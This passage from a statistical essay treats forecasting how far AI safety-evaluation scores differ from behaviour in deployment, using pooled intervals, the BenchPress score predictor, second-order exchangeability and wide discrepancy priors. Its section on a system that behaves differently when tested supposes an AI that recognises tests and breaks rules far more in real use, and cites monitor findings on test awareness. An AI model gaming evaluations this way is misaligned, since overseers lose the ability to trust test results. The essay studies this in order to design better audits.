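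Assuming that all nine categories vary equally from release to release gives more reasonable intervals. The pooled standard deviation is 0.61 with 18 degrees of freedom, the multiplier falls from 4.97 to 2.43, and every category gets a factor of about 4.3. The resulting interval is probably too wide for harassment and too narrow for self-harm, but pooling avoids treating three values that happen to be close together as proof of stability.

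All of these intervals assume that the fourth release is like the other three and that OpenAI forecasts it with the same simulation, but OpenAI has since changed the simulation.

### Predicting new models' scores from older ones

Some structure does persist between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table without gaps. Their method, BenchPress, works on the logit scale for percentage scores and predicts each missing score as

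overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + interaction

The interaction comes from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

They then imitated the arrival of a new release. For each of 27 models, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest:

| Known scores for the new model | Median error |
|---|---|
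| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The improvement is partly an artefact, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. If ten of a model's 30 scores are known, a third of the errors are zero, and the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. Even so, an error of about five points after five tests is good evidence that older models are informative about newer ones.

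The experiments also suggest that releases are not fully exchangeable. BenchPress made better predictions for the newest third of models when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest third (p = 0.002). Removing models with very similar score profiles made predictions worse, but removing models from the same company had no clear effect. An analyst who uses data from earlier releases should therefore give more weight to recent releases and to those with similar score profiles.

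BenchPress predicts test scores from other test scores. A new model could fit the old pattern of scores perfectly and still behave differently in use, so BenchPress's success doesn't show that the discrepancy between scores and behaviour stays the same from one model to the next. In OpenAI's data, the pattern of errors over categories changed from release to release.

### Second-order exchangeability

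Full exchangeability is a claim about entire probability distributions, and few people have well-founded beliefs in that much detail. Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, work only with means, variances and covariances for this reason. Units are second-order exchangeable if they all have the same mean and variance and every pair has the same covariance. If the sequence could continue indefinitely, each unit is then a common part plus a residual of its own:

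simulator i = M + Rᵢ

where the residuals are uncorrelated with M and with one another. Climate scientists apply this to sets of climate simulators. They also assume that the real climate has the same covariance with every simulator, which gives

reality = M + U

where U is the discrepancy between reality and what the simulators have in common. In the slides *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles* (Rougier, Goldstein and House, 2010), the average of m simulators has an error variance of

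Var(U) + Var(R) / m

Adding simulators shrinks the second term but not the first. If Var(U) is 0.25 and Var(R) is 1, the typical error falls as follows:

| Simulators | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

This is a compromise between two older views, which *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes as not entirely satisfactory. One treats each simulator as the truth plus its own error, which amounts to setting U to zero and implies that enough simulators would remove all uncertainty. The other treats the real climate as one more simulator, which makes Var(U) equal to Var(R).

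If several organisations test the same AI system, their evaluations correspond to the simulators. Disagreement among the evaluations helps estimate Var(R), but a fault they share, such as looking like tests, belongs to U, so they could agree closely and all be wrong. Rougier and colleagues set Var(U) by judging the quality of the simulators. Evaluators would have to judge the quality of their evaluations in the same way or use paired data.

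The weaker assumption also widens the intervals. An analyst who doesn't assume a normal distribution can't use 1.96 standard deviations for a 95% interval. Goldstein and colleagues cite a rule that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. With a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the 95% interval then extends by a factor of 20 in each direction, compared with a factor of 7 for a normal distribution.

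### A system that behaves differently when tested

The hardest case is a system that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Suppose it breaks a rule in 2% of tests and 20% of real cases. Evaluators fit a model to four fifths of their tests and use it to predict the rest. The predictions are accurate, the residuals show no pattern, and the model passes every check that Youngman and Stephenson applied to their windstorm model.

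No check on test data could do better, because a system that breaks the rule 2% of the time everywhere would be equally likely to produce the same results. More varied tests don't help either if the system recognises them all. In Goldstein and colleagues' terms, the difference is external to any experiment in which every version looks like a test. Williams and colleagues found some evidence that awareness matters in practice. Monitors reading GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that awareness of a test affected its decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments.

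A small random sample of real use can detect the difference here. If the rate in use were 2%, three or more violations in 30 cases would occur about 2% of the time. At 20%, they would occur about 96% of the time. Rare behaviours require far larger samples. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 with similar reliability takes about 10,000 cases. If auditors find no violations in n cases, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million cases would take about 30 million cases.

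Before release, there is no real use to sample. Replayed conversations and less test-like versions of a task can reveal that a system behaves differently when tested, but finding no change is weak evidence against this if the system recognised every version as a test. Registering a forecast before release makes the first audits afterwards a proper test of the discrepancy model.

### Why a wide prior is better than none

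The gap is worth modelling even though the data may contain no information about it, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is exactly zero. Goldstein and colleagues discuss a crude alternative, adding something like a 10% error to every statement about the real world, and call it "far better than ignoring discrepancy altogether".

The costs of error are also lopsided. Suppose the true discrepancy has mean zero and standard deviation τ, and an analyst states a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the analyst gave to the true value. On average, the wrong standard deviation adds

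ln(s/τ) + τ²/(2s²) − ½

| Stated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 10.4 |
| One third | 2.9 |
| Correct | 0 |
| Three times | 0.65 |
| Five times | 1.1 |

Overstating the standard deviation fivefold incurs a smaller penalty than understating it threefold. The penalty grows without limit as the assumed standard deviation, s, approaches zero, which is the assumption of no gap.

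Analysts still need to justify a wide prior. They should write it down before they see the results, list the ways tests differ from use, and compare the prior's width with past errors. With a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, for example, the error for calculator hacking would be about three standard deviations from zero. The prior's mean needn't be zero. If there is reason to think a system behaves better when tested, the prior should favour a higher rate in use.

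A wide prior, however, supports few reassuring claims. Suppose a developer has to be 95% sure that a system breaks a rule in less than 1% of real cases. Ignoring sampling noise, an analyst who assumes no gap would accept any test score below 1%. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the score has to be below 0.19%, and with a standard deviation of 2 it has to be below 0.04%. If audits of similar tasks show no average gap and reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, a score of 0.44% is enough.
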